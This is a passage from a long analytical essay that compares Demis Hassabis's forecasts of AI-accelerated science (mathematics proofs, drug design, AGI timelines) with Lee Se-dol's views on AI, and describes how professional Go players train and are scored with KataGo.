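| 125 or more | Less than 0.0001% | Less than 0.001 |

The contributions add up to 2, and DeepMind proved that the average is indeed exactly 2. The proof doesn't establish the individual shares, because other distributions have the same average. For example, the average would also be 2 if 75 per cent of fields had one element and 25 per cent had five. The proof also covers only the prime 5, which is one important case of the Cohen–Lenstra predictions.

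新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) recounts that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn settled the average for the prime 3 in 1971, and that nobody had since done the same for the next prime, 5. The best earlier result for 5, by Kannan Soundararajan in 2000, limited the total 5-torsion over all fields up to size X to roughly X^(5/4). Since the number of fields grows in proportion to X, the average could still have been as large as about X^(1/4), which is 1,000 for X = 10^12, far above 2.

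Two systems of AI agents, Cogentic and Aletheia2, did the work using an internal version of Gemini 4. The only human collaborator was Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University and a visiting researcher at DeepMind. Cogentic then wrote the main theorems in Lean, the language AlphaProof also uses, and Lean accepted them without any added assumptions.

Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*, also describes a second, 70-page paper that puts an upper limit on the average of the squares of the 3-torsion sizes. An average alone can come from a few fields with enormous values. The limit on the squares rules that out, so a definite share of quadratic fields have a class group whose size is divisible by 3.

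A week earlier, Google had posted six other papers by Cogentic. *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026) reports that the system worked from the bare problem statements with no mathematician involved. One paper gives a new method for factoring large whole numbers, a task whose difficulty protects much of the world's encrypted data. The fastest practical method, the number field sieve, relies on unproven assumptions. Cogentic's method needs no such assumptions, and its running time grows in the same general way as the sieve's. This is the first improvement in the proven limit on running time since 1992.

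Cogentic's method is too slow to break codes, though. The formula for its running time has a constant of 105 in the exponent, compared with about 1.92 for the number field sieve. For a 2,048-bit number, a common size in cryptography, that gives roughly 10^1900 steps, while trying every possible divisor would take only about 10^308.

Mathematics therefore fits Hassabis's prediction very well, though these results don't meet one of his standards. He told Manyika that asking the right question is the hardest part of science, and that a truly creative system would propose a meaningful conjecture instead of just solving one. People posed all of these problems, most of them decades ago. The distinction is fair, but many great mathematicians have spent their careers on other people's questions, and a period in which so many old problems have been solved in a few months deserves to be called a golden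 age.

It is less clear how much this helps the rest of science. Engineers already simulate fluids with approximate methods, and a proof that the exact equations can blow up under a specially constructed force won't change how they build aircraft. The agents that found the proofs may matter more than the theorems if they can do similar work in fields where no program can check the answers.

### Drugs designed with AI

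Medicine is the hardest of those fields, because the only conclusive check on a drug is to give it to people and wait. Trials usually have three phases. In phase 1, researchers test the drug's safety in a small group. In phase 2, they look for signs that it helps patients, and in phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group.

Hassabis's drug company, Isomorphic Labs, had not reached phase 1 trials by mid-November 2026. In a February interview for Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), he said it had about 17 drug programmes. Some of its cancer drugs were in early preclinical tests, which companies do in the laboratory and in animals, and he hoped to start moving towards human trials by the end of the year. AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026)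 reports that the company's earlier goal had been the end of 2025.

Isomorphic Labs reported in February that its drug design engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how drug-like molecules fit onto proteins. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026), the engine also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind, which helps chemists decide which molecules are worth making. A molecule can fit its target and still bind too weakly to be useful.

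Investors are convinced by Isomorphic Labs, which raised $5 billion on 17 November, bringing its total to $7.7 billion over three rounds. Two days later, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a research collaboration with the drug company MSD. But in its funding announcement, the company reported only "positive preclinical results", and Hassabis spoke of driving its first programmes "towards clinical trials". It doesn't seem to have announced a first patient by early December, so there is still no evidence that its drugs work in people.

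Other companies are further ahead. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target protein and to design a drug against it. The drug, rentosertib, is for a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. In June 2025 *Nature Medicine* published a phase 2a trial in which 71 patients in China took either rentosertib, on one of three dosing schedules, or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 who took the highest daily dose as a single dose, and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. This is encouraging, but groups this small can easily differ by chance, and the trial was mainly meant to test safety.

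Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has gone further. Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with software from the company Schrödinger, and its current owner, Takeda, reported in December 2025 that the drug had met the main goals of two phase 3 trials. People disagree on whether to call it an AI drug, because the software combines machine learning with older physics simulations. If it counts, it shows that computer-aided design can contribute to a drug that works. It isn't a cure, and psoriasis already had several good treatments.

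### Why faster design is not enough

Hassabis told Fortune that it takes on average 10 years to get from understanding a disease target to a market-ready drug, and that only about 10 per cent of drugs succeed. He didn't break down the 10 years, so suppose that finding and preparing the molecule takes four of them, and trials and approval take six. The table shows what happens when AI improves different parts of the process. Everything in it except the first row's total and success rate is an assumption.

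| Scenario | Design and laboratory work | Trials and approval | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years | 10% |
| Design 12 times as fast | 4 months | 6 years | 6.3 years | 10% |
| Success rate also doubles | 4 months | 6 years | 6.3 years | 20% |
| Trials also twice as fast | 4 months | 3 years | 3.3 years | 20% |

Designing a drug 12 times as fast gets it to patients only 1.6 times as fast. Even if design were instant, the drug would take six years to reach patients. Some of that time is unavoidable, because a company can't learn in three months whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years.

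Success rates are a bigger problem than speed. In an industry analysis of 2011 to 2020, about 52 per cent of drugs passed phase 1, 29 per cent of those passed phase 2, 58 per cent of those passed phase 3, and regulators approved 91 per cent of those submitted. Multiplying these together gives an overall success rate of about 8 per cent, close to Hassabis's figure. Phase 2 has the lowest success rate because it is usually the first real test of whether the target matters. A molecule can bind its target perfectly and still do nothing for the patient if the disease has a different cause.

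AI seems to have helped most at the step before that. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that, by the end of 2023, 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1, but only 4 of 10 had passed phase 2. Raising the phase 1 rate from 52 to 88 per cent, with the other rates unchanged, would lift the overall success rate from 8 to about 13 per cent. That would be very valuable to drug companies, but almost nine in ten drugs would still fail. Ten drugs is also too small a sample to show whether AI has improved the phase 2 success rate at all.

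The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, who writes a blog on drug discovery for the journal *Science*, has made this criticism of AI drug companies for years. He argues that finding molecules faster does little to address the main reasons drugs fail, which are choosing the wrong target and unforeseen toxicity. Isomorphic Labs appears to accept part of this argument, since it plans to spend some of its new money on partnerships to understand how diseases work.

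The word "all" makes Hassabis's claim much harder to meet. Doctors know of around 7,000 rare diseases (some counts are higher), and roughly 95 per cent of them have no approved treatment. One new treatment for each of these within 20 years would mean more than 330 approvals a year, whereas the US regulator's main drug centre approved 50 new drugs in 2024 for all diseases together. At a 10 per cent success rate, companies would have to start trials of about 3,300 drugs a year for these diseases alone. The real number could be much lower, because one drug sometimes treats several diseases and doctors may be able to adapt a single gene-editing method to many different mutations, but most treatments aren't cures.

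### Hassabis's reply

Hassabis told Fortune that companies must eventually test drugs in people to make sure they are safe, and in October he acknowledged that developing and testing AI-designed drugs takes time, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026). He compared scientific progress to systems that improve slowly at first and then make a sharp leap. If he is right, the small number of AI drugs in trials today is a poor guide to the number in ten years.

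His best argument is about cost and scale. In a conversation at Stanford University that McDowell (2026) published in June, he said AI could cut drug discovery from years to months, and the cost of a drug from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less. Isomorphic could then earn money from diseases common in rich countries and develop cures for diseases in poorer countries without needing a return. This argument partly answers the problem of long trials. If each drug needs six years but thousands can go through trials at the same time, the number of cures can rise enormously even though no single drug arrives much sooner.

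But that only works if trials get cheaper too. One large phase 3 trial can cost tens of millions of dollars or more, and rare diseases often have too few patients to test several drugs at once. AI might help by identifying the patients most likely to respond, which allows smaller trials, or by finding early signs in the blood that a drug is working. Regulators would have to accept that evidence.

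In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech went from the genetic sequence of a new virus to an authorised vaccine in less than a year. Governments were spending billions, companies overlapped the trial phases, and the virus was spreading so fast that trials with tens of thousands of volunteers produced a clear result within months. Few diseases offer such conditions, but the example shows that developing a vaccine or drug doesn't always have to take ten years.

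Hassabis has also criticised his own field for promising too much. He said at Stanford that there should be 20 AlphaFolds by now, and that people in AI had to "stop talking in the hypothetical about curing cancer and actually cure cancer". In October he told the Wall Street Journal that he saw difficult things ahead but no insurmountable barriers, as 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports. There may be no insurmountable barrier to solving any particular disease, but that is much weaker support for the claim that all of them will be solved by 2046, and the 10-year version of that claim looks very unlikely.

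### Energy and materials

Hassabis told Manyika that solving fusion, weather and materials design would open up whole new fields. Weather forecasting has progressed the most of the three. GenCast, a Google DeepMind model published in *Nature* in December 2024, was more accurate than the leading European forecasting system on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 measures. Such models can learn from decades of weather records. Better forecasts help grid operators plan for wind and solar power.

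Results in materials science have been more disappointing. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 380,000 stable new crystals, which might include better battery parts or superconductors. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials. Even when a crystal is predicted to be stable, chemists still have to work out how to make it and whether it is useful.

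In fusion, DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory showed in 2022 that reinforcement learning could control the magnets that hold a superheated gas in place. It was good engineering and a fairly direct use of the ideas behind AlphaGo, but it solved one of many problems in building a working power station. Even a perfect reactor design would take years to build, license and connect to the grid, much as a promising drug takes years to test in clinical trials.

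### Is science as a whole speeding up?

If a golden age is under way, it should eventually be visible in ordinary research as well as in famous results. The best large study, by Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They trained a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers had used AI, then compared scientists who had used AI with those who hadn't. The AI users published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations and became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

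Science as a whole didn't benefit in the same way. Hao and colleagues mapped papers so that those on similar subjects were close together, and measured how widely groups of papers spread out. Research that used AI covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of subjects than research without it, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 per cent less. AI seems to draw scientists towards the same popular problems, probably those with plenty of data.

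AI may not have caused the whole threefold difference in output, because ambitious and well-funded scientists probably take up new tools first. The narrowing of 4.63 per cent is also fairly small, and most of the papers used older kinds of machine learning rather than the agents that produced the mathematics of late 2026. Still, Hassabis's own criteria for choosing problems would lead one to expect such a narrowing, because they favour problems with a lot of data and a clear objective. A golden age built on such problems could bring great advances in some fields and very little change in others.

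The threefold difference is also well short of what Hassabis expects. He told Manyika that AI tools could make human experts ten or even a hundred times more efficient over the next decade. Nobody has measured anything close to that across science. In an often-quoted paper, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that AI helped scientists at one company discover 44 per cent more materials. MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data, so the result is not reliable evidence.

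Three Nobel laureates discussed how AI would change the future of science at an event in Seoul on 20 September 2026. The announcement for the *Nobel Prize Dialogue* (2026) stated that AI was already transforming the speed of research and the standards for validating it. *노벨상 수상자들이 본 AI 과학혁명* (송, 2026), an article in the Korean daily ETNews, reports that the laureates and other speakers expected AI to be a powerful tool for solving hard scientific problems. They also thought it would become more important for people to work out cause and effect and to stay in control of the whole research process, because AI can't take responsibility for the results.

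This is broad support for Hassabis's optimism from people who don't work for Google, but it is opinion, not measurement. The point about cause and effect matters especially for drugs. An AI system can find thousands of proteins that are more common in sick people, but a drug helps only if it acts on one that contributes to the disease rather than just resulting from it.

### How soon will AGI arrive?

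Hassabis expects AGI to speed up all of this. He would test for it by training an AI only on knowledge from before 1910 and checking whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Kanchwala calls this the Einstein Test in *'It's Soon'*.

In Seoul, Hassabis told President Lee that AGI could arrive by about 2030, less than four years away. Financial News put "within five years" in its headline the same day, but the translated article quotes him as saying AGI had been "brought forward by five years", which is almost certainly a mistake. At Stanford he gave 2030 again, plus or minus a year. In October he said AGI was two to three years away, which means late 2028 to late 2029. That overlaps with the early end of his Stanford range, although the press reported it as a big change.

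Other forecasters use different milestones. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, a period that included the Seoul visit. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The survey also included superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

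The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, concentrates on AI that does AI research. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a date for an "automated coder", an AI so good at programming that an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved on to two harder milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which would be more useful to a company than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, and the second is AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task.

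| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Hassabis | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | About 2030 |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (median) |
| April–May 2026 | Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | AGI at the level of strong professionals | 2050 (median, if it comes before 2100) |
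| April–May 2026 | Superforecasters in the same survey | AGI at the level of strong professionals | 2047 (median, if it comes before 2100) |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

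Different definitions can't explain such a large gap. Beating top experts at virtually everything is harder in most respects than beating a 90th-percentile professional, yet the AI Futures Project gives the harder milestone roughly even odds before 2028. The median expert in the survey gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, a 25 per cent chance that this would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two gives the easier milestone only about a 20 per cent chance by 2039. Hassabis's forecast falls between the two groups' forecasts, but much closer to the AI Futures Project's.

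Recent events support the shorter forecasts. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would be 80 per cent reliable on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The panel's 2025 forecast for the Millennium Prize problems also looks much too cautious now.

The AI Futures Project has also been too cautious. Its November update relies mainly on an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the use of AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4 per cent in even their most aggressive forecast. But METR's plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and Lifland and colleagues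 published quickly and warned of possible errors in their modelling. Their dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development down. AGI around 2030 is therefore a reasonable forecast, while 2027 depends much more on a recent trend continuing.

Hassabis's comparison with the Industrial Revolution is harder to test, but the Forecasting Research Institute did something similar when it asked panellists to place AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale of technologies. Experts gave a 35 per cent chance to the level of electricity and another 35 per cent to the two levels above it, which include agriculture and the rise of humans. They took seriously the possibility of a change as large as Hassabis describes, but thought AI would more likely than not fall short of it by 2040.

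AGI could help medicine most by working out which targets matter, since so many drugs fail because they act on the wrong one. If it arrived in 2030 and immediately designed the right drug for every disease, but trials and approval still took six years, those drugs would reach patients in 2036, at the end of Hassabis's 10-year timeline. His 20-year timeline leaves time for failures and second attempts, provided hospitals and regulators can handle thousands of extra trials at once.

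## What did Lee mean by losing the initiative in thinking?

Lee's April warning is too short to interpret by itself, but his many public remarks about AI since 2019 make some readings more likely than others. He makes several different claims in those remarks and doesn't always distinguish between them.

### Why he retired

Lee submitted his resignation to the Korea Baduk Association in November 2019, aged 36. According to CNN, he told the Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He thought his one win against AlphaGo had probably come from a bug in the program, although in 2016 he had said he wouldn't trade that win for anything.

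AI wasn't his only reason for retiring. Futurism, summarising the same interview, mentions that he had left the Korean professional league over how it handled money, and that his nationality kept him out of the leagues in China and Japan. The point about China is puzzling, because Korean professionals often play in the Chinese league and Lee had too. He was also losing to human players, and Kazinform's *Go master Lee Se-dol, the only human to beat AI AlphaGo, retires* notes that he had hinted at retirement in March 2019 after a defeat by Ke Jie. Few Go professionals stay at the top into their late thirties, so Lee might have stopped soon anyway. In later interviews, he talks mostly about AI.

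That December, Lee played his farewell match against another program, HanDol. According to MyDaily (2019), the Korean internet company NHN supplied HanDol and helped organise the three games, and the program had beaten five leading Korean professionals in January. Lee expected to lose the first game even with a two-stone head start. He won it, then lost the second game on equal terms and the third with a two-stone head start again.

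### Go as an art

In June 2020, Lee said on a Korean television show that he wouldn't become a professional again if he could go back. The Asia Business Daily reported that he had approached Go as an academic and artistic pursuit, and that AI had made him question whether it was really that valuable. By then he attributed his win against AlphaGo to luck.

Lee explained the point about art better in a March 2024 interview with Google Korea. He said the Go he had learned was an art in which two players each thought alone, then met to create a single masterpiece. Learning from AI felt to him like looking at an answer sheet. Before AI, strong players could disagree about an opening for years, and a player's choice was partly a matter of taste. A modern program gives each move a score, so a student can look up the best one without working out why it is best.

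Lee also took a more cheerful view on the same visit to Google Korea. In his essay for Google's blog, he wrote that students could learn far more by studying games played by AI. Both statements can be true, because a student can learn more from an answer sheet and still enjoy the subject less.

He was gloomier a few months later. In a New York Times interview, *Defeated by artificial intelligence, a legend in the board game Go warns* (Wakabayashi and Young, 2024), he said that losing to AI meant, in a sense, that "my entire world was collapsing". He could no longer enjoy the game, so he retired. He also said people used to be in awe of creativity and originality, and that much of this had disappeared since AI came. But Wakabayashi and Young write that he is "not a doomsayer" and that he expected AI to create some jobs as well as replace others. The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol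 still seems to be struggling with AI* calls his worry about changing values anecdotal, which is fair, since his evidence was mainly his own experience.

### Working with AI

Since Lee began teaching at UNIST in 2025, he has talked more about what people can do with AI. That April he told a press conference that the ability to collaborate with AI mattered more than skill at using it. According to UNIST, he also said the world now needed people who could create games like Go, rather than people who were just good at playing it. A year later, Hassabis set almost the same task as his test of true creativity in AI.

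Lee Se-dol discussed his students in a conversation with Honglak Lee, the chief AI scientist at the Korean company LG's research laboratory. In LG AI Research's *AI Scientist & AI Victor*, he said that older people can apply AI to what they have already learned, while people in their twenties haven't had time to build that foundation. He thought the most important things were to ask questions creatively and to judge AI's answers independently and challenge them.

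Lee also argued in that conversation that he would probably beat a Go master from 200 years ago, but only because he had studied everything players had discovered since, not because he had a better mind. He hoped working with AI might improve human thinking itself. That would be the opposite of losing the initiative, so he evidently doesn't think the loss is inevitable.

On 9 March 2026, Lee returned to the Four Seasons Hotel, where he had played AlphaGo, for an event held by the Korean AI startup Enhans. He told its AI agents in ordinary language what kind of Go program he wanted, and they built it in about 20 minutes. Kim Hyun-dong reports in *Can't stop AI in Go* that after a few moves, Lee said the program felt stronger than AlphaGo and didn't seem like something a human could beat. He said, "Now we are entering an era of collaboration."

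It was an impressive demonstration of how quickly agents can write software, but it shows less about Go. Even AlphaGo Zero trained for much longer than 20 minutes, so the agents probably built their program around an existing Go engine. A few moves also aren't enough to compare the program with AlphaGo. Still, the event is a good example of the division of labour Lee recommends, since he decided what the program should do and the agents built it. He could easily tell whether it had the features he had asked for, but judging its moves would have been much harder.

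### What he said after April

Lee's most useful comments on the April warning came a week later, on 6 May, when he appeared at UNIST with Lee Chang-ho, the former champion he had grown up trying to beat. UNIST's *Beyond the Answer* reports Lee Se-dol as saying that AI could give stronger and faster answers, but people still had to decide which questions were worth asking and how to understand and apply the answers. The Asia Business Daily's *A Decade After AlphaGo... Lee Sedol and Lee Changho* adds that he defined judgment as the ability to make your own choices even in unfamiliar situations.

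On 15 May, MSN published *Lee Sedol stresses human initiative over AI in changing era* (2026). The headline suggests that the April report reflected a real theme of Lee's, but it is a journalist's summary and weak evidence of his exact words.

In July he spoke to chief executives at a business forum on the island of Jeju. Jo (2026), in *The Match of the Century Against AlphaGo*, quotes him as saying that "conviction, philosophy and narrative are things only humans have". He told the executives to keep these but give up their fixed ideas. According to the daily 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026), his view is that humans set the direction and AI shows overwhelming ability within limited areas.

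At the same forum, Lee said that an improved AlphaGo had amazed him in 2017, but when AlphaGo Zero appeared he couldn't even be amazed, because he no longer understood the intention behind its moves. He thought people in other industries were also using AI without really understanding it.

Lee explained his retirement most clearly in an August interview with Financial News. He had assumed that he would inspire people by advancing Go technique or showing other players a way forward. Once he had to understand and follow AI, he couldn't see what he had left to show them, and his work as a player lost its meaning.

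This is probably the best guide to what he meant in April. In Go, a player has the initiative when the opponent has to keep answering their moves. Lee had expected others to answer his ideas, but he found himself answering a machine's. The August interview supports this interpretation even if "initiative" was the translator's choice of word and Lee didn't intend a Go metaphor.

Lee's joke about losing his job to AI isn't quite accurate, since he resigned and professional Go still exists. His older brother, Lee Sang-hoon, was still playing professionally in 2024 and training with AI. Lee lost his reason for doing the job, which is different from being replaced by a company. He recognised that other people do face being replaced, and said that more companies had stopped hiring new graduates altogether. In both versions of the interview, he advised people to develop their own thinking. Financial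 News also summarised him as saying that people who want to use the tools well should first acquire their own knowledge and ability.

On 9 September, Lee sounded more positive about Go at a conference that the newspaper held with the science ministry. He said professionals had studied AI for so long that they were starting to play a distinctly human game again. He estimated that a player who understood just three out of ten moves suggested by AI could be among the very best. Financial News also reports him saying that Go had shown how quickly people's abilities rise as they learn from AI. If so, the loss of initiative he described in August may have been temporary for the profession, though it ended his own career.

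In October, Lee Se-dol promoted a KBS series called "Unemployed Lee Se-dol". Over five episodes, he tries manual jobs that AI can't yet do, including washing the windows of tall buildings and delivering yogurt drinks, according to *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* (Lee Yoon-seo, 2026). The title is a joke, since he still lectures and designs board games, and it reflects how he presents himself more than what he argues.

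### His ties to AI companies

Google paid Lee to play the 2016 match. In 2024 he helped Google Korea celebrate its 20th anniversary, signed a Go board for the company and wrote that he was eager to see its AI "shape a brighter future for humanity". He received the plaque in April 2026 as an honour. UNIST gave him a leading role in announcing its plan to use AI throughout its teaching, research and administration.

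His connection with LG is much older. In LG AI Research's conversation, he recalls being sponsored at about 15, and wearing a shirt with the company's logo and a smartwatch during the AlphaGo match. For Enhans, the connection with Lee is clearly commercial. WikiTree (2026), a Korean news site, published an item about the March demonstration and marked it as an Enhans advertisement. In it, Lee predicts that AI will be a powerful helper in solving scientific problems that people have failed to solve. Neither the advertisement nor Kim Hyun-dong's report gives a fee for his appearance.

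These ties are a reason to discount some of his optimism, particularly what he said at company events. They are a weaker reason to doubt his regrets, because he expressed those to the companies too. He made the answer-sheet comparison in an interview with Google Korea, and he told LG's chief AI scientist that it was frightening how something he had devoted 30 years to could lose its meaning in an instant. His advice that people must learn to use AI well or fall behind deserves more caution, because it benefits companies that sell AI and universities that teach it.

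### Four different claims

Lee's remarks contain at least four claims, and evidence for one of them isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

| Claim | Fact or value? | How to test the factual part |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes the meaning out of a craft | Mostly value | Ask many professionals whether they value their work less, and count how many leave |
| People stop forming their own judgments | Fact | Give some people AI help, take it away, and compare their decisions with other people's |
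| People should set the direction while AI does the work | Mostly value | Compare the questions and goals that people and AI systems choose |
| Society will divide between those who use AI well and everyone else | Fact | Measure how well people use AI, then follow their results for several years |

Lee knows best how AI changed what Go meant to him, but he can't speak for everyone. The Decoder contrasts him with the chess champions Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, who can't beat the best programs either. Carlsen has called AlphaZero his hero, and Kasparov has said that AI hasn't hurt chess. The difference may come from what each player wanted from the game. Someone who mainly wants to beat other people can still do that, but Lee wanted to discover things about Go that nobody knew. Even Lee said in 2024 that he might learn Go again and enjoy it, though he had doubts about doing it professionally.

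The claim about judgment comes closest to the April warning, and experiments on people who depend on AI can test it. But they can't settle whether giving up your own judgment is always a mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person gets 70 out of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, an AI gets 90 right, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree 34 times, and the AI will be right in 27 of those cases. Someone who always follows the AI will therefore get 20 more decisions right than someone who always trusts their own judgment. The best possible result is 97, for a person who follows the AI except in the seven cases where they somehow recognise that they are right and it is wrong.

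If the AI improves to 99 out of 100, even perfect judgment about when to overrule it adds less than one correct decision per 100. So the practical case for keeping the initiative gets weaker as AI gets better, at least for questions with a right answer. People would still need to notice rare but serious failures, like AlphaGo's after move 78. They might also want to make their own decisions for reasons other than accuracy. And many important questions, such as which career to choose, have no known right answer to check against.

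Lee's view that people should set the direction depends partly on his claim that only humans have conviction, philosophy and narrative. He doesn't say how anyone could tell whether an AI had a conviction. He has also said it is too early to state the limits of AI, so it is risky to base the human role on something AI supposedly can't do. A stronger argument is that people have to live with the results, so they should choose the goals even if an AI could choose well.

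Lee also overstates AI's freedom from fixed ideas. In The Korea Times' *'AI's future hinges on smarter users, better chips, new business models'* (2026), he says AI can be creative because human preconceptions don't confine it. That describes AlphaGo Zero much better than the version that beat him. It fits chatbots badly, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing that contains those preconceptions. A person who gives up their own fixed ideas and follows a chatbot may be adopting other people's fixed ideas.

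Lee's fourth claim is that AI will create a "gap society". He expects the gap between people who only ask AI questions and people who use it as an agent to become as wide as the gap between those who can read and those who can't. His evidence is that the best Go players pulled further ahead once everyone had AI. A test of this claim on society would have to define good use of AI separately from success, or the claim would be true by definition. The claim also complicates his warning about losing the initiative, which is about people who rely on AI too much, because the gap society mainly concerns people who use it too little. The two are consistent only if how people use AI matters more than how much they use it.

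### Where he and Hassabis agree

Hassabis predicts a renaissance and Lee gives a warning, but they agree on several points. Both see AI as a partner, expect it to help solve old scientific problems, and think that asking the right question is especially important. Lee's optimism depends on "clear principles and standards", which resemble the guardrails Hassabis calls for. In 2024, Lee also told Google Korea that the most important thing was to control the speed of development, according to The Asia Business Daily. That would be difficult if AI changes the world as fast as Hassabis predicts.

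Lee and Hassabis differ more clearly about what will remain for people to do. Lee reserves conviction and the choice of direction for humans, whereas Hassabis expects AGI to have all human cognitive abilities. His Einstein Test would require an AI to come up with a new theory of physics. If an AI passed, it would be hard to argue that ideas must come from people, though people could still decide what to do with them.

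They also judge AI by different results. Hassabis talks mostly about discoveries, and a patient who needs a new drug has little reason to care whether a person or a machine designed it. For Lee, much of the value of Go was in working out the moves himself, so a better move from a machine couldn't replace what he had lost. Scientists may feel both ways about their work, as a biologist might who was delighted that AI had cured a disease but sorry not to have found the cure.

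## What has a decade of AI done to professional Go?

Professional Go is an unusually good test of Lee's warning. Since about 2017, every serious player has been able to study with a program stronger than any human, but has had to play official games without one. Those games therefore show what players have learned from AI rather than what they can do with its help. Records of professional games also go back many decades, so researchers can compare today's players with those who never saw a strong program.

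By most measures, professionals now play better than they did before AlphaGo, especially in the opening. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from understanding rather than memorization, and whether the best players gained the most, as Lee believes.

### How professionals train

Professionals used to pick up new ideas by going over top players' tournament games and discussing them with colleagues, as *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) describes. They still do, but now they usually have KataGo open as well. *PGD* (2022), which presents a large collection of professional games, lists the program's three main outputs for any position:

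- The win rate, which is each side's estimated chance of winning.
- The score difference, which is how many points one side leads by.
- A list of recommended moves.

The score difference, which early programs of the AlphaZero type didn't give, is useful because the win rate can be a poor measure of a mistake's size. In a close game near the end, a one-point mistake can turn a likely win into a likely loss, while in a one-sided game a ten-point blunder may hardly change the win rate. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) explains that KataGo's training also included handicap games and positions that arise only after bad mistakes. This makes it better at analysing games between people.

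A player typically loads a finished game, looks for the moves where KataGo's estimates dropped, and tries other continuations to see how the numbers change. KataGo doesn't explain its recommendations in words, so the player has to work out the reasons from these tests or just memorise the recommended move. Players memorise long sequences for the corners, where most games begin.

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, is famous for this kind of study. He opens KataGo every morning and follows the blue spot that marks its top move, according to Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*, a commentary that draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. He has called it "almost like an ascetic practice". He thinks KataGo played a massive role in his rise to first place, which he reached around 2020, when the program became much stronger.

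Lee said in September that players used to spend the day before a game resting or looking over game records, but now practise with AI until just before they play, according to Financial News.

### How a program scores a human move

Researchers use KataGo's estimates to mark human play. In the largest study of this kind, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used this formula:

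Decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's choice gives a 52 per cent chance of winning and the player's gives 49 per cent, the move scores 97. A move that matches KataGo's choice scores 100. (The lead author is Minkyu Shin, a marketing researcher in Hong Kong, not the player.)

In one-sided games, the formula gives the losing player high scores even for terrible moves. A player whose best move gives only a 3 per cent chance of winning can't lose more than 3 points, so any move scores at least 97.

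A bigger problem is that the method is partly circular. Professionals train with KataGo, which is then used to mark their games, so copying it raises their marks even where it is wrong. KataGo is sometimes wrong, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs built to make it lose. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned a trick from such a program and beat a KataGo bot in 14 games out of 15. He surrounded one of the bot's groups in a large loop, and the bot didn't detect the danger until too late.

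KataGo's win rates are also based on both sides continuing to play about as well as KataGo, so a move that works only with perfect follow-up can score higher than a simpler one that would win more often for a human. Similarly, Lee's move 78 won him the game even though KataGo has an answer to it.

Ratings provide an independent check on the program's evaluations because they are based on wins and losses. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) reports that players with higher ratings lose less win rate and fewer points per move, as measured by the program. The evaluations therefore do reflect real strength, at least among players from the same period. Ratings can't confirm the comparison across time, since a professional in 2020 can't play against their 2010 self.

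### Did professionals get better?

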